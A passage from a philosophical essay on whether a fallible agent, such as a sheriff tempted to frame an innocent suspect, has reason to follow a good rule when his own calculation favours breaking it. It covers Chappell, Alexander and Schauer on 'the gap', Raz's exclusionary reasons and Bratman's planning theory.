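Chappell claims only that the sheriff should lower his estimate if he recalls how unreliable he is on such matters. But the circumstances that make people calculate badly also make them less likely to recall that they might be doing so. With a crowd outside and ten minutes to decide, the sheriff is likely to calculate badly and unlikely to review his past mistakes. If he never thinks of them, one can still fairly say that he acted irrationally given the evidence available to him, but that criticism would not have helped the suspect.

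The natural reply is that he should have better habits, just as a master archer doesn't work out the wind speed. In *Naïve vs Prudent Utilitarianism*, Chappell argues that violating someone's rights for a vague greater good shouldn't usually even occur to a prudent utilitarian, just as it doesn't occur to a prudent driver to swerve into oncoming traffic. *Writing Sample* similarly argues in a footnote that a complete calculation should support the rule, but people should generally act on good dispositions without doing the calculation.

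This deals with the problem of memory, but the six steps now explain why the sheriff's habit is a good one and no longer describe how he decides. The habit will also keep him from framing anyone in the rare case where all the evidence, including the evidence about his reliability, favours framing someone. So a smaller version of the original conflict returns, between a habit that is best overall and an act that the evidence supports.

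Many people don't have such habits anyway. Chappell's *The dangers of a little knowledge* suggests that people who are irrational in one way may be better off with a second mistake that limits the damage. For example, someone who is inclined to act on crude calculations will do less harm if she also believes that violating rights is wrong whatever the results. Chappell, a utilitarian, thinks this belief is false. She would do as little harm with a true belief about the importance of results if she also had a proper distrust of crude calculation. The danger is that she will learn enough to reject the false belief without learning that distrust.

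The sheriff who frames people fits this description. He has learned that rules are only tools, but not how bad his calculations are. Chappell's argument will work on him once he accepts the evidence about his record. Until then, he would be safer with a rule he didn't regard as a tool.

### Clear exceptions

If a rule has authority only because the agent is unreliable, it loses that authority wherever the agent is reliable. Chappell and his co-editors accept this. The *Introduction* to moral methodology on their textbook site, utilitarianism.net, treats it as obvious that you should lie or break a promise if lives depend on it. Following a normally reliable rule when you somehow know for sure that it will do harm this time would seem like "rule worship", J. J. C. Smart's charge against rule utilitarians. Chappell also allows for hypothetical exceptions such as ticking bombs, and points out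 that moderate deontologists, who think constraints give way when enough is at stake, must allow for them too.

Like Heiner's condition, Chappell's argument gives a better judge less reason to keep the rule. Hooker notes in *Acts or rules?* that act-utilitarianism generally allows the best rules to differ from person to person. This seems odd when applied to framing innocent people. Chappell's best reply is probably that nobody is anywhere near reliable enough for the difference to matter. He expects most people who believe they are the rare exception to be wrong.

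The sheriff can apply the argument to his sense of clarity as well as to his original calculation, since his judgement that a case is a clear exception can also be mistaken. Suppose he regards ten cases in a thousand as clear exceptions, and six of them are. If the stakes are equal, he should override the rule in all ten, however poor his other calculations are. If only two were real exceptions, he should follow the rule in all ten. So he needs to know how often he has been right when he felt sure, which few people record.

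In *The train to crazy town*, from June 2026, Chappell discusses whole chains of moral reasoning that lead to extreme conclusions. One danger is that speculative causes will crowd out the needs of people alive now, and his remedy is to divide resources among several credible moral outlooks. The other is that a plausible argument will lead someone to do something terrible. Because people calculate so badly, he thinks harmful or norm-breaking acts are likely to backfire even when the arguments for them look plausible, and that people should stick to commonsense moral constraints to limit the damage from their mistakes.

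Limiting the damage isn't quite the same aim as making the best estimate. A constraint might sometimes stop the sheriff from doing something that has positive expected utility even after he has counted his unreliability. The conflict would then remain, and he would need another reason to follow the constraint, such as a special aversion to the worst outcomes. If the constraint only blocks acts that a full estimate would also reject, the 2026 position is the same as the 2006 one in more cautious language. I suspect Chappell intends this second reading, since he presents the constraints as a pragmatic heuristic.

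### Whether to calculate at all

The six steps are for a sheriff who has already done a calculation, and they don't settle whether he should have started. A full calculation is harder than the one he did because he would also need to know how often similar calculations fail, how badly, and which ones count as similar. Hooker says that even the best available calculation of expected utility is normally "fairly rough, quite speculative, and somewhat impressionistic", and adding a rough estimate of one's own reliability is unlikely to change that.

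Utilitarians can reply that expected utility is the standard for a good decision but doesn't have to be the method for making one. According to *The Cluelessness Objection*, another page on utilitarianism.net, people may do best by that standard if they rely on heuristics instead of trying to work out the odds of every possible outcome. The sheriff could then follow his rule without estimating anything. This seems sensible, but, as with the two bicycles, a reason not to start calculating is not evidence that a particular answer is wrong.

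The difference matters for one of Hooker's complaints about act-utilitarianism. He imagines someone who keeps a promise because act-utilitarians have advised him to follow good rules. They then tell him he acted wrongly, because breaking the promise would have done slightly more good. He understandably asks whether he was supposed to follow their procedure or abandon it.

If the agent followed the rule because his own calculations are unreliable, Chappell has a good answer. Given all the evidence, breaking the promise didn't have a higher expected utility, so following the rule also maximised expected utility. If breaking it would in fact have turned out better, this is a case of what Parfit calls blameless wrongdoing.

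But people also have rules and loyalties for reasons that have nothing to do with mistakes. One of Hooker's reasons against routine calculation is that people who reliably cared about everyone equally would have no friendships or close families, and would be much less happy. In his example, someone could donate a kidney either to her forty-year-old sister or to a twenty-year-old stranger. The stranger may well have more to gain, and seeing this doesn't take a sophisticated calculation. Hooker thinks she should normally favour her sister, and an act-utilitarian might agree that the world goes better if people have this kind of loyalty. Still, doubting her own arithmetic gives her no reason to think her sister would benefit more.

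## The view that one can rationally adopt a rule yet not rationally follow it

Chappell wants to show that a sheriff with good reason to adopt his rule also has good reason to follow it. Alexander thinks someone can have good reason to adopt a rule without having good reason to follow it. He uses *the gap* to refer to the possible difference between the act that all our reasons favour and the act that we have good reason to make our rules require. This gap can exist even when the rules are the best ones available.

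Even if framing a suspect would be for the best in a few cases, it doesn't follow that the rule against framing people should have an exception for those cases, because fallible people would have to apply the exception. In the earlier example with 1,000 cases and equal stakes, a ban that ended "unless framing him would do more good" would lead to 18 justified framings and 98 mistaken ones. The ban does better without the exception, even though breaking it would be best in the 20 cases that fall in the gap.

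Breaking a good rule may also weaken it, for example by encouraging other people to break it with less excuse. This doesn't close the gap, because Alexander already counts it among the consequences of the act and claims that the balance of reasons can still favour breaking the rule. He adds that legal rules would not create a gap if they exactly matched moral rules, but he finds it highly implausible that a whole legal system could consist of such rules. Most legal rules are blunt, and they are useful because people can easily follow them and check whether others do.

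### Rules that give way to strong reasons

Alexander was responding to Schauer, who had described two ways of deciding that fall between ignoring a rule and treating it as absolute.

Someone who practises *rule-sensitive particularism* makes the best decision she can in each case, but considers the value of having the rule when she decides. A sheriff who decided this way would ask how much harm framing someone would prevent and how far it would undermine the rule against framing people.

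*Presumptive positivism* is Schauer's account of how rules work in American law. "Positivism" here means the view that the law is a limited set of recognised rules, distinct from a society's moral and political norms. On this account, judges apply the recognised rule unless they have a very strong reason not to, and they look only briefly for one. In *United States v. Locke*, a badly drafted statute required people to file "before December 31", and the Supreme Court ruled against people who had filed on December 31. But in *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York court refused to let a man inherit from the grandfather he had murdered, although the rules on wills made no exception for murderers.

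Alexander represents the presumption as a weight, w, in favor of keeping the rule. The net advantage of breaking the rule is the gain in the particular case minus the damage to a valuable rule. Here are three invented cases with w = 10.

| Gain in this case | Damage to the rule | Net advantage of breaking it | Balance of reasons | Absolute rule | Presumptive rule, w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
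| 3 | 5 | −2 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| 9 | 5 | +4 | Break | Keep | Keep |
| 20 | 5 | +15 | Break | Keep | Break |

With an absolute rule, the cases at +4 and +15 are both in the gap. The presumption removes the case at +15 but not the one at +4, where the rule still requires obedience although the balance of reasons favours disobedience. This is why Alexander says that presumptive positivism narrows the gap without closing it. Lowering w to 3 would remove the case at +4, but a case at +2 would still be in the gap. Only w = 0 would eliminate the gap.

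A rule with w = 0 would require people to follow it unless the reasons for breaking it outweighed the reasons for following it, including the rule's own value. This is rule-sensitive particularism written into the rule itself, and Alexander argues that it can't work. People would decide almost as they would have without the rule, so the rule would have hardly any value. Breaking it would then do hardly any damage, and the 5 in the table would shrink towards 0. In the first case, the net advantage of breaking the rule would rise from −2 to almost +3, and people would break it. Rule-sensitive particularism can therefore only be a way of deciding whether to obey rules worded differently.

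The same effect makes presumptive rules a little worse than the table suggests. Alexander points out that a presumptive rule is less valuable as a rule than an absolute one, so people who weigh its value will break it more often. If breaking the presumptive rule did 2 units of damage instead of 5, the first case would come out at +1. The balance of reasons would then favour breaking the rule while the presumption still required keeping it, so the case would move into the gap.

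Finding another reason to obey, such as an oath the sheriff may have sworn to uphold the law, doesn't solve the problem either. Alexander doubts that a promise can create a reason to do something one should otherwise not do, since nobody could become obliged to steal a dime by promising enough people to steal it. But even if the oath did give the sheriff a reason to obey, it would remove from the gap only the cases where it made obedience the better act. To remove them all, it would have to outweigh every possible reason to disobey.

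### Schauer's reply

In *The Rules of Jurisprudence*, a reply to his critics, Schauer called the gap "essentially unbridgeable" and said that his only major disagreement with Alexander was over whether Schauer had been trying to bridge it.

Some critics argued that Schauer's two ways of deciding were really the same, because anyone who gives a rule presumptive weight will give it the weight she thinks it deserves, which is what a rule-sensitive particularist does anyway. Schauer agreed that this is true of someone who decides for herself, case by case, how much weight the rule should have. But he thought such people often undervalue rules, so whoever designs the system might want them to give rules more weight than they would choose.

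A rule-sensitive sheriff who is sure that nobody will find out can count the damage to the rule as almost 0 instead of 5, whereas a sheriff under a fixed presumption has to use the full weight even if the reasons for it seem not to apply. Schauer thought that a person could even impose such a presumption on herself if she knew that she tended to underestimate how much one violation encourages others.

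He argued that a presumption needn't turn into case-by-case weighing. He imagined officials who must obey a rule or be punished, except where obedience would lead to moral horrors like those behind the Nuremberg trials. This "Nuremberg rider" technically makes the rule presumptive, but he expected that officials would normally act just as they would under an absolute rule.

A presumption matters most where breaking the rule has only a small net advantage. Schauer largely accepted the legal scholar Margaret Radin's suggestion that these cases will be morally trivial, but added that the stakes may be large on both sides and nearly equal. He also thought that rewards and punishments could make officials follow rules in more important cases.

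### Imposing a rule and following it

Schauer called the gap the "asymmetry of authority". He assumed, for the sake of argument, that it is irrational for anyone not to do what she thinks best, all things considered. Even so, someone designing a system for many decision-makers can rationally try to stop them from acting on that basis, if they are likely to make more mistakes using their own judgement. Schauer compared a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand with one that makes ten. Preferring the first isn't immoral just because its six mistakes include some that the second would have avoided.

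Schauer's example was a police officer who wants to bug a suspect without a court order, which the law allows only in certain emergencies, none of which applies. The officer concludes, perhaps correctly, that the surveillance would prevent dangerous crimes and that none of the usual abuses is likely. Schauer granted that bugging the suspect could reasonably seem the best thing to do, but he was reluctant to let the officer revise the rule. In the abstract of *Imposing Rules* (2005), he says that most writing on rules concentrates on the people subject to them, and that the rationality of imposing a rule differs from the rationality of following it more than people commonly appreciate.

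The person who imposes the rule can try to make it rational to follow by punishing people who break it. They could punish all violations, including those that turn out well. Schauer thought this would work if officials did it, but that they would find it hard to punish someone for doing what was best. He suggested instead punishing only the violations that turn out badly, and punishing them very severely. Suppose that a justified framing does 1 unit of good, a mistaken one does 1 unit of harm, and the sheriff counts his own punishment on the same scale. Without punishment, he will frame someone whenever he is more than 50 per cent sure that it is justified. If a mistaken framing also brings him a punishment of 9 units, he will have to be about 91 per cent sure.

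That would deter doubtful sheriffs, but not those who are 95 per cent sure and wrong. Alexander objected that too many people would still break rules by mistake. He also thought that officials would be uncomfortable punishing honest mistakes, and that they might have good reason to break their own rules about punishment. The same gap would then arise for those rules.

Alexander still holds this view in *A Wonderful Professional Relationship Surpassed Only by a Personal One* (Alexander 2026), a memorial essay for Schauer, where he calls the gap "ineliminable" and says that neither of them ever saw a solution. He quotes what they wrote about Abraham Lincoln, who refused to accept the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Dred Scott*, the 1857 decision that denied citizenship to Black Americans. They thought the Court could have been right, from its own perspective, to demand obedience, and that Lincoln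 could have been morally right to disobey.

We can easily see how two people could be in this position, but the sheriff made the rule for himself. In his reply, Schauer said that authorities may have reason to treat people as Hare's proles, who can't be trusted with critical thinking, while those people should treat themselves as archangels. He defended this as a way to protect third parties, such as suspects, from other people's moral mistakes. It is hard to take both attitudes toward oneself. Alexander mentions self-deception and myths about the law's authority as ways of making people more obedient than they have reason to be, but a sheriff who needed them could not follow his rule while clearly understanding why he had it.

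### Rule worship

J. J. C. Smart thought it irrational to follow a rule when we know that breaking it will have better results. Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, imagined a rule that gives the best possible results in 99 per cent of cases. He considered it an excellent rule of thumb, but thought it "monstrous" to obey it if we have worked out the consequences, have perfect faith in our impartiality, and know that breaking it this time will have better results. This would be *rule worship*, treating a useful tool as an idol.

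Smart compared the case to that of sailors who find their position from an almanack that is right 99 per cent of the time, but who could also calculate it directly. It would be absurd for them to do the calculation, find that it disagreed with the almanack, and trust the almanack regardless. But Smart added that if the sailors were likely enough to make slips in the calculation, they might be right to trust the almanack.

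Suppose that a navigator makes slips in 2 per cent of his calculations, independently of the almanack's errors, which occur in 1 per cent of cases. In 10,000 calculations, he will be right and the almanack wrong about 98 times, and he will be wrong and the almanack right about 198 times. So when they disagree, the almanack is about twice as likely to be right, even though the navigator is right 98 per cent of the time. He should trust his own calculation over the almanack only if he makes slips less than 1 per cent of the time. The charge of rule worship therefore applies to people who know they are right, or at least are more reliable than the rule, and not to the sheriff.

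In his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973), Smart also discusses an argument by David Lyons that seems to close the gap between adopting a rule and following it by revising the rule. If an exception to a rule would have the best results, the rule ought to include it. Once the rule includes every such exception, it requires the same acts as act-utilitarianism. Smart suspected that the only rule that could cover every unforeseen case was "maximize probable benefit".

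This is true of rules for people who never make mistakes. Schauer called Lyons's argument "both correct and beside the point", because the important rules are those that one person makes and another applies. Adding an exception affects the acts of everyone who wrongly thinks it covers their case. Sherwin (2016), in *The Importance of 'The Gap'*, similarly thinks that rule-sensitive particularism might succeed if everyone were omniscient and never reasoned badly.

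### Blameless wrongdoing and the transmission principle

It seems odd that someone could be right to adopt a rule and wrong to follow it. The oddity comes from the principle that one ought to do whatever a good strategy requires, which philosophers call a *transmission principle*. Chappell rejects it in the fact-based sense of "ought", and Alexander rejects a version that the philosopher Rolf Sartorius called the Reflection Principle.

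In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued against such principles with a case adapted from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so that threats no longer influence him and the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. It is rational for the man to take the drug, but his actions under its influence are irrational.

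Parfit's example of *blameless wrongdoing* involves a mother, Clare, who gives her child a benefit when she could have given a stranger a much greater one. If the right act is always the one with the best results, she acts wrongly. But she acts out of love for her child, and it would be worse overall if she lost this love. Parfit concluded that she does wrong without deserving blame. Clare's position is like that of Hooker's kidney donor, and we can explain it without doubting her arithmetic.

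These cases show that transmission can fail, but the sheriff's case differs from both. The drugged man benefits from being in a certain state, whatever he then does. Clare's love has good results elsewhere that make up for the loss to the stranger. The sheriff's rule helps him only through the acts it requires. Each time he refuses to frame someone who looks like an exception, he can expect a better result than if he framed them, by about 0.69 units in the earlier example. The principle may be false in general but still true of rules that people adopt only because they make mistakes.

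### What the sheriff can know

Of the 20 cases in the gap, 18 would look like exceptions to the sheriff, but he couldn't tell them from the 98 cases he would mistake for exceptions. The other two wouldn't look like exceptions to him. So, if Chappell is right, there is no case in which he should break the rule, in the evidence-based sense of "should".

This suggests that, for someone like the sheriff, the gap is mostly a difference between facts and evidence. In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit (2001) held that reasons come from facts, whereas the rationality of an act depends on the agent's beliefs. Alexander defines the gap in terms of what we have "reason to do". If that depends on the facts, the sheriff can have reason to frame someone in 20 cases and still be rational never to do so. Sherwin makes the stronger claim that following a rule in the gap may be irrational "in some sense",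 partly because it requires ignoring evidence about the case at hand. But the record of similar judgements is also evidence about that case.

The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd holds an extreme version of the view. In *Why You Should Be A Law-Abiding Anarchist (Except When You Shouldn't)* (2005), she thinks that she should violate a rule if doing so would in fact serve the reasons for it better, and that the danger of her violating it by mistake on another day is "quite irrelevant". She is right that a future mistake wouldn't make today's act wrong. But the weaknesses that would cause such a mistake may also be affecting her judgement today, and her past mistakes are evidence of this. Hurd herself lists fear of moral error as a good reason to look to rules for guidance.

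The problem is more serious for someone who makes a rule only for himself. He leaves out an exception because he expects to misapply it. If he is right, his belief that the exception covers the present case is weak evidence that it does. If he is wrong, and would apply it well, the best rule for him includes the exception. Either way, he doesn't have both the best rule and good evidence for breaking it, as long as his reliability and information stay the same.

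Most rules are for more than one person, and those who adopt a rule may have different evidence from those who follow it. Suppose that one sheriff in ten is an expert who wrongly sees an exception in only 1 per cent of ordinary cases, instead of 10 per cent. Per 1,000 cases, the expert would frame 18 people rightly and about 10 wrongly, for a net gain of about 8 units at equal stakes, while an ordinary sheriff who made exceptions would lose 80 units. Legislators who can't tell the experts from the rest should ban all framing. So should legislators who can usually tell, because one ordinary sheriff who passed as an expert would cancel the gains of nearly ten real ones. Yet an expert with good records of his past judgements has evidence that favours breaking the ban. The legislators can rationally adopt the ban and the expert can rationally break it because they have different evidence about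 the expert, even if nobody is ignorant of the facts of the case.

The gap also remains when a person's reasoning is too simple to go badly wrong. In another of Smart's examples, a man on a desert island promises a dying friend to give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, he sees that a hospital would do more good with it, and nobody else knows about the promise. Smart thought it would be most rational for the man to give the money to the hospital, and also most rational for other people to condemn him if they found out. He admitted that in practice he would probably keep the promise. The man may have some doubt about his motives, but he has little reason to doubt that the hospital would do more good. A general exception for cases where breaking a promise seems to do more good would still be a bad one, since it would cover many cases in which people were less honest or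 less well informed.

Finally, a case can be clear when it comes up and yet be hard to describe in advance. Schauer mentions a restaurant with the rule "No dogs allowed" and a customer with a well-behaved guide dog. The owner can easily add an exception for guide dogs, and the waiters will apply it correctly. But a police dog may later chase a burglar into the restaurant. "No dogs, unless there is a good reason" would let in the police dog, but also the dog of any customer who thinks he has a good reason to bring it. So the owner does better to keep the short rule, even though the waiter should break it for the police dog.

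## The view that a rule is a reason to set one's own judgement aside

Alexander's gap appears when one adds up all the reasons for and against an act and compares the total with what a good rule requires. Joseph Raz thought some reasons don't belong in that sum. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) he distinguished ordinary reasons, which count for or against an act, from second-order reasons, which are reasons to act or not to act on other reasons. An *exclusionary reason* is a second-order reason not to act on certain reasons. Raz thought a rule gives people both an ordinary reason to do what it requires and an exclusionary reason.

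### Ann's investment

Raz's best-known example is Ann, who hears late in the day about a complicated investment that could be very profitable but is risky. She has to answer that evening, but after a long and difficult day she knows she is in no state to judge the deal. Although it may look good to her and she may be unable to say what is wrong with it, she turns it down because she has a reason not to act on her own view of its merits.

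If tiredness were an ordinary reason against the deal, a large enough profit would outweigh it, just as a strong enough reason outweighs the presumption in Alexander's model. But Perry (1989), in *Second-Order Reasons, Uncertainty and Legal Theory*, explains that for Raz an exclusionary reason always prevails over the reasons it excludes, simply because it is of a higher order. If Ann's tiredness excludes the apparent profit, it does so whether the profit is a thousand pounds or a million.

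This doesn't make every rule absolute, since an exclusionary reason may exclude only some reasons. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, gives the example of a promise to meet a friend for lunch. The promise excludes being a bit tired, or preferring a neighbour's brunch, as reasons for not turning up. But an elderly relative's urgent need for help can still defeat the promise.

The excluded reasons also remain good reasons. According to Moore's *Requiem for a Concept* (2023), Raz saw nothing wrong with someone going through the excluded arguments for amusement, as long as she didn't trust her judgement enough to act on it. He also accepted that a person could miscalculate, fail to do what the rule required, and by luck do what all the reasons favoured. Ann would be lucky in this way if she accepted the deal by ticking the wrong box and it made her rich.

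### When a rule binds someone

An exclusionary reason needs a justification, or anybody could make a bad rule binding by announcing it. Raz justifies such reasons with the *normal justification thesis*, which says that a directive normally has authority over a person if she is more likely to act on the reasons that apply to her by accepting it as binding than by following her own view of them. Raz mainly had other people's directives in mind, but Perry points out that a person's earlier self may be the more reliable judge. On this view, if Ann decided while rested never to invest when exhausted, and she does better by following that rule, it binds her.

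Under the thesis, as under Heiner's condition, whether a rule binds someone depends on how reliable the rule is compared with that person, so it may bind one person and not another. Hurd, in *Challenging Authority*, quotes Raz's example of someone who knows a great deal about cars and has an unimpeachable character. He may have no reason to accept the government's authority over whether his own car is roadworthy. The expert sheriff may likewise have no such reason to obey the legislators' ban on framing. So Raz's view does not close the gap for people who judge better than the rule.

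Raz also had an argument about double counting. Suppose a doctor tells a patient to take a drug because her blood pressure is high. If the patient counts the instruction and her blood pressure as separate reasons to take the drug, she has counted the same fact twice. Rosen (2014), in *Two Logics of Authority*, quotes Raz's conclusion that a directive should "exclude and take the place of" some of the other reasons.

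Rosen thinks that authority has more than one basis, and that the basis affects what people should do when they find a mistake. If a patient follows her doctor only because the doctor is likely to be right, she loses that reason when she discovers that the doctor is wrong. Someone who has agreed to accept a majority vote still has a reason to accept it after concluding that the majority was wrong. The sheriff adopted his rule for its reliability, so he is like the patient and loses his reason to follow the rule when it is wrong, but only if he can tell that it is.

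### Clear mistakes and great mistakes

A rule protects people from their own errors only if they follow it even when they disagree with it, so they must sometimes follow it when it is mistaken. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz distinguished clear mistakes from great ones, using the example of adding some thirty numbers. If exactly one of the numbers has a fractional part but the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps only by a half. A total that is wrong by thousands may look fine until someone checks the addition step by step.

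People could reject clear mistakes and still get most of the benefit of relying on someone else's arithmetic. To find great but unclear mistakes, they would have to redo the sum, which is what relying on someone else was meant to avoid. Raz therefore denied that great but unclear mistakes generally free people from a directive. He left open whether clear ones do.

Suppose the sheriff's rule forbids planting evidence on an innocent person, and he is running a training exercise in which a volunteer plays the suspect. Applying the rule here would be a clear mistake, and he can see this without weighing a riot against a prison sentence. If he thinks that framing a real suspect would prevent a massacre, he is claiming that following the rule would be a great mistake. To support that claim, he needs the kind of calculation that he adopted the rule to avoid.

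Heiner's condition supports Raz on clear mistakes in the rule, because the sheriff will seldom see a clear mistake where there is none and so can safely make an exception. But the condition also depends on the size of the mistake, so high stakes can justify exceptions even when most of them are wrong. The best defence of Raz's position is the earlier example of occasional blunders, in which an enormous apparent advantage was usually a sign of an enormous error.

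Perry separates two features of a clear mistake. It is easy to notice that something may be wrong, and a person who notices can be fairly certain that it is. Perry uses the second feature to define an *epistemic threshold*, the degree of certainty at which a person should stop deferring. It may be sensible to stop when one is only fairly sure, for example if the authority is only moderately better than oneself and its decisions are sometimes erratic. Perry also slightly corrects Raz by pointing out that spotting a clear mistake takes some familiarity with the underlying reasoning, though not a complete review of it. Even in the addition example, one has to know how a single fraction affects the total.

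### Acting against the balance of reasons

Hurd thinks it is irrational to act on an exclusionary reason. She begins with a driver waiting at a red light at two in the morning, on a deserted road with perfect visibility. A basic principle of rationality, she says, is that people act on the balance of reasons as they see it, and here the balance favours driving on. She asks how it could be rational to keep waiting just because someone has given an order.

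She turns the question into a dilemma. If a command bars someone from acting on the reasons against an act, there is little point in his considering them or the other reasons for the act. The command is then his only reason. If an act is rational simply because someone commanded it, then it would be rational to fly a kamikaze mission if ordered to. If the act must also meet some further standard, then the command doesn't justify it.

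Hurd expects Raz's followers to reply that only the commands of a legitimate authority count. The reply works well for the sheriff, who has reason to follow his rule because it forbids framing people and because such rules have done better than calculations like his. He has no similar evidence for a rule about standing on his head. Hurd objects that the reply divides reasoning into two stages, in which one first establishes that the authority is legitimate and then follows it without reexamining the reasons for thinking so. This would be a serious fault if the sheriff had learned something new about his own reliability and ignored it, but if he has learned nothing new, looking again would give the same answer.

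Whether the sheriff satisfies Hurd's principle when he follows his rule depends on what "as they see it" covers. He does if it covers the poor record of his calculations, as Chappell thinks it should. Hurd accepts something close to this for Ann. She agrees with Raz that declining the deal may be the only rational course, but disagrees about why. She says that tiredness is a reason for belief and not for action. It gives Ann grounds for thinking that the deal has faults she can't see, and those faults would be ordinary reasons against it.

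### What does an exclusionary reason exclude?

Michael Moore, another legal philosopher, debated the idea with Raz from the 1980s onwards. Moore thinks "exclusionary reason" has several possible meanings. Raz used it to mean a reason not to be motivated by certain considerations. But people who give orders or receive promises usually care whether the other person does what was ordered or promised, not about his motives.

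Exclusion might instead mean that some considerations no longer affect whether an act is right. Moore thinks many people see promises and moral prohibitions this way but are wrong, because good and bad results always count for what they are worth. He compares these results to water behind a dam, a comparison Raz suggested to him. Someone standing below the dam doesn't see the water until it spills over, but all of it helps to raise the level.

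Moore prefers to explain advice and one's own past decisions in terms of attention. If Ann's earlier decisions are better than those she would make tonight, she has reason to believe that she should leave them alone, and so a reason not to think the matter through again. Like the lesson of Hooker's two bicycles, this is a reason not to start calculating, so it is less useful to a sheriff who has already finished calculating.

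Recent critics have concentrated on motives. Adams, in *In defense of exclusionary reasons*, quotes an objection from Daniel Whiting's 2017 paper *Against Second-Order Reasons*: "you cannot do something for a reason for a reason". If someone offers you £100 to carry an umbrella, on condition that you do it because you like the colour, you can carry the umbrella, but you can't earn the money by deciding to have that motive. Areias (2022), defending Raz in *Getting Exclusionary Reasons Right*, argues that exclusionary reasons determine which reasons a person ought to act for, which is not up to her, and that they are not reasons to choose a motive. The objection also has little force in Ann's case, because she can avoid acting on the apparent profit by declining the deal.

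Heuer discusses a harder problem from Ezequiel Monti. David has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but he is exhausted after work. Suppose that the balance of all reasons favours staying at home, but the promise excludes his tiredness as a reason for doing so. He stays at home because he believes an unreliable neighbour who says that it will snow heavily. He has done what the balance of reasons favours and has not acted on an excluded reason, yet he has still wrongly broken his promise. An account on which promises only rule out acting on certain motives can't explain why breaking it was wrong.

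Heuer's solution is to add that people ought to act on the balance of the reasons that are not excluded. She derives this from the claim that someone who reasons correctly and knows which reasons are excluded can decide only on those that remain. This addition repairs Raz's account but makes motives less important to it. A sheriff who reasoned this way would leave out his local calculation and decide on the basis of everything else.

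### Rules as indicators of the balance of reasons

Some of Raz's critics think that rules never exclude other reasons. In *Three Concepts of Rules*, Moore (1991) attributes to Hurd, Alexander and the legal philosopher Donald Regan the view that commands and promises create new reasons only for belief, as evidence about the reasons people already had. Regan calls rules that work like this *indicator rules*, in the sense that a barometer indicates rain without causing it. Hurd explains that many rules are good evidence because customs have survived testing by many generations, and legislatures can gather facts and hear opposing arguments.

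Perry's alternative keeps second-order reasons but makes them more flexible. A *reweighting reason* is a reason to treat another reason as stronger or weaker than it seems. Exclusion is the special case in which the weight is zero. Raz rejects partial deference to an authority, because a person who keeps some trust in her own judgement will sometimes depart from the better judge. Perry accepts this for the sake of argument but says it isn't obviously true.

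The earlier bell-curve example suggests that Raz was nearly right about poor judges. The sheriff's calculation deserved some weight, but only 0.1, which would practically never lead him to break the rule. If his errors were a third as large, the right weight would be 0.5. He would then break the rule in about 2.3 cases in 1,000 and gain 2.4 units in total compared with always following it, whereas a perfect judge would gain about 42. A poor judge therefore loses almost nothing by excluding his calculation altogether, and he avoids the work of finding the right weight.

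By the same arithmetic, whether Ann's tiredness is a reason to decline depends partly on how similar deals turn out. Suppose that she estimates a profit of £2,000, and that similar deals lose £1,000 on average. If she were rested, her estimate might deserve a weight of 0.8, and the best estimate would be a profit of £1,400. If she is so tired that it deserves only 0.2, the best estimate is a loss of £400, and she should decline. But if similar deals make £500 on average, the best estimate is a profit of £800, even when she is this tired. Tiredness can hide a deal's advantages as easily as its faults, so Hurd's explanation needs the further assumption that deals like this one are usually bad, or that a bad one would do her a lot of harm.

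Raz's explanation has a similar difficulty. If Ann excludes everything she thinks about the merits, she has no more reason to decline than to accept. She needs another reason to decline, such as a rule to turn down offers when she is exhausted, and that rule is good only if such offers tend to be bad.

On Raz's account, Ann may still believe that the deal is good while declining it. Neither the indicator reading nor metacoherence, the principle Chappell relies on, allows this. If Ann still expected to profit after fully allowing for her tiredness and counting the risk, it is hard to see what reason she would have to refuse, so the indicator reading seems better on this point. It can also explain double counting, since an instruction based on a patient's blood pressure adds little evidence for someone who already knows the blood pressure and what it implies. It leaves out a mostly practical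 point, that Ann can follow her rule without estimating how tired she is or how deals usually turn out. Regan remarked in *Reasons, Authority, and the Meaning of "Obey"* that his view and Raz's look very similar from a distance, although the two still found many things to disagree about.

Exclusion has a clearer role when nobody doubts the agent's judgement. Raz's example is Colin, who promises his wife that he will choose their son's school only by what is best for the boy. Colin may know exactly how much a private school would cost him. His promise excludes the cost anyway, even though the cost is a real burden and gives no reason to think he has miscalculated. Adams compares exclusion to the American rule that keeps illegally obtained evidence out of criminal trials. A jury must ignore an illegally obtained confession even if it is reliable. In Adams's version, exclusion concerns justification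 instead of motive. The confession can't help justify the verdict because of the kind of decision the jury is making. The sheriff, by contrast, ignores his calculation only because it is likely to be wrong.

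## The view that a settled policy need not be reopened

On Raz's account, the sheriff may work out that framing the suspect looks best and then decline to act on his answer. Michael Bratman's account applies earlier, before the sheriff calculates. If he has sensibly decided never to frame anyone, he may have no reason to reconsider, and unless he reconsiders, he will never have an answer that conflicts with his rule.

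Bratman developed the underlying theory in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). People are short of time and prone to mistakes, so they make plans because they can't decide everything at the moment of acting. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, gives the example of someone who decides to go to a conference. She leaves details such as which sessions to attend for later, but she stops considering a faculty meeting scheduled for the same time and starts thinking about how to get to the conference. This works only if her plan is fairly stable, since she could hardly buy a ticket if she reopened the question every morning.

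The theory assesses people's dispositions to keep or reconsider their intentions as well as their individual acts. According to Sherwin, a person acts rationally in carrying out an intention without reconsidering it if she formed it rationally, her dispositions about when to reconsider serve her long-term interests, and she applies those dispositions reasonably to the present case. Her act can then be rational even if a fresh look at the reasons would have favoured a different act.

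Heiner's arithmetic also applies to the question of when to think again. In Heiner's calculation, the sheriff did best by using his judgement only when there was an immediate threat to many lives. So a reasonable disposition can include conditions for thinking again, but such a disposition is good only if the sheriff can recognise those conditions.

Richard Holton's lecture notes *Strength of Will* (Holton 2009) describe a case in which reconsidering would give a better answer. A ship's instruments show an attacker somewhere within a 30-degree arc. The captain could wait, calculate the exact position and fire a single missile. But she expects more attacks that will need her attention, so she decides to fire a barrage across the whole arc when the best moment comes. She knows that if she reconsidered then, she would rationally change her plan. The plan is still good because it uses extra missiles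 to save time.

### Resolutions and shifts in judgement

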